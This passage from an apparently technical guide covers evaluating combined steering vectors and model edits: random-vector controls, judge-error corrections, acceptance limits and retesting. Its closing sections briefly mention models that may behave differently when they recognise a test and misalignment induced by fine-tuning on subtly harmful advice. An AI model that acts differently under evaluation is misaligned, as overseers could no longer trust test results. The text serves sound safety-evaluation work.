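The order of interventions needs testing only where it can affect the results. Fixed vectors added at the same layer have the same effect in any order, so the company doesn't need to reorder the three in the example. If it replaced the toxicity vector with a weight edit, it should compare an honesty vector extracted before the edit with one extracted after it. For two lasting changes, such as a corrected fact and compression, it should build the model in both orders and calculate the order sensitivity for every outcome, including the safety behaviours. With three lasting changes, there can be six orders to compare.

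Once the company has found an interaction, random vectors can help explain it. Suppose honesty is 72% with H alone and 64% after adding S. If honesty averages 70% when S is replaced with random vectors of the same length, about 2 of the 8 lost points come from the size of the extra push and the other 6 from something specific to the style vector. Zeng and colleagues did not include such a control in their tests of trait pairs.

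One random vector is not enough as a control, because a single random vector can itself shift the target measure. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the measure by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 random vectors for each of 109 settings, and their average effect was close to zero, compared with 12.4 points for the real vectors. It also used two stricter controls. The first was vectors built from the same examples with the labels randomly swapped within pairs, and the second was random vectors scaled until they disturbed unrelated text as much as the real vector did. Neither had much effect on the target behaviours.

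### Written answers and imperfect judges

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and score, but a steering vector may capture the answer format instead of the behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions where A meant "taboo", B meant "normal" and C meant "expected". When they reassigned the letters, the vectors in aggregate still pushed more strongly towards the old letters than towards the old meanings. If a company builds two vectors from questions where the desired answer is always A, both may push towards A, and a multiple-choice test could make them appear to combine perfectly. Shuffling the answer letters during both extraction and testing reduces this risk.

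Tests on written answers can also give the opposite result from multiple-choice tests. In two Llama 2 models, Gao and colleagues found that a refusal vector strongly affected multiple-choice scores but did not increase refusals in written replies. A sycophancy vector did the opposite. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, sycophancy in written replies rose and fell with steering as intended, but hallucination increased slightly whether the steering was meant to raise or lower it.

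Most tests of written answers rely on another model as a judge. If the judge correctly flags a share q₁ of toxic replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes a share q₀ of the others (its specificity), the true rate follows from the measured rate p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a measured rate of 14% corresponds to a true rate of 10.6%. If it is equally accurate in every cell, its false positives cancel out when the interaction is measured in percentage points, and the measured interaction is 85% of its true size.

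But steering can make the judge's accuracy differ between cells. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces broken text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, for instance by scoring nonsense as hallucination. Suppose the true toxicity rate is 11% and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12% only in the full combination. The measured toxicity rate there would be about 6 points higher as a result, which would look like a three-way interaction even if there were none. A separate coherence score gives warning of this.

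Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when they are the same before and after a change to the model. A house-style vector changes the text the judge reads and so could change its biases, which means the company needs to check this assumption by having people label replies from all eight cells. Gao and colleagues had people score 180 replies covering every model, behaviour and strength in their written test, and these scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.93. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that corrections based on few labelled examples can be unstable, so a much smaller sample may not be enough.

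Rare behaviours are the hardest to judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms dominate the measured rate when violations are rare. If 1% of replies are toxic, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of harmless replies, it flags 2.9% of all replies, and more than two thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. A measured rate of zero is no more informative if the judge misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that no correction can recover the true rate when the judge flags nothing.

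### Acceptance limits

Before the test, the company should decide which results would stop the deployment. For the example, it might require that:

- each vector improves its own target by at least 5 points when added to the other two;
- no untargeted safety behaviour gets worse by more than 3 points compared with the untouched model;
- coherence stays at 85 or higher;
- capability falls by no more than 3 points.

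The full combination in the table meets the toxicity and style requirements but fails those for honesty, jailbreaks, coherence and maths. Without limits set in advance, a team might excuse these failures because toxicity fell from 40% to 11%.

The limits should apply to the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, not to the measured score. A test that is too small then leads to rejection, whereas a rule that rejects only statistically significant harm is easier to pass with a small test. If 10% of jailbreak results change between two versions, equally often in each direction, the company would need about 870 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is less than 3 points.

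*How Far Can You Steer?* applied this kind of rule to single vectors. For each behaviour and direction, it considered only strengths for which the pessimistic estimate of the loss on three general benchmarks stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points, and chose the one with the largest effect. It then tested the chosen strengths, unchanged, on new questions. The intended effects averaged 12.5 points at selection and 12.4 on the new questions, but the chosen strengths met the capability limits less often.

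| Allowed loss | Nonzero settings chosen, of 56 | Passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Some of the failures at the 1-point limit are probably due to noise. With 1,500 questions and 10% of answers changing at random, the pessimistic estimate is about 1.6 points below zero even if there is no real loss. A company that wants a 1-point limit needs a larger test. If it chooses a new setting after a failure, checking that setting on the same questions would defeat the purpose of the second test.

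### Retesting after a change

The results apply only to the model, interventions, strengths, prompts and decoding settings tested. Updating the model, correcting another fact in it, compressing it further or rewriting the system prompt can change how the vectors interact. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should retest at regular intervals as well as after known changes.

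Changing how long a model reasons before answering also calls for a new test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The two models' shares of aligned answers about self-interest differed by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30 points with reasoning off. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could reveal an existing problem that its tests missed.

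A retest can start with the full combination alone, using the old prompts and the same version of the judge. With a new judge, the company couldn't tell whether the model or the scoring had changed. If any score moves by more than its limit, the company can rerun all eight cells to find which interaction caused it. If none does, the company should still record how large a change the test could have missed.

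### What a passed test cannot exclude

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If 3,000 replies contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, because a failure rate of 3/n produces no failures in n independent trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, a service that sends a million replies a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. The bound assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the judge recognises every failure.

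The test also misses harm to anything it does not measure. The settings that met the 3-point limit in *How Far Can You Steer?* were chosen using three benchmarks, none of which was maths. These settings lowered accuracy on school-level maths problems by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 individual losses were statistically clear. Single-question tests also miss interactions that develop over a long conversation, where each steered reply becomes part of the next prompt.

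Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan could not rule this out but found no sign of it, since the questions that looked most like a test showed as much change as the others. A low failure rate on a fixed set of jailbreaks does not put an upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed, because attackers keep searching until they find a prompt that works.
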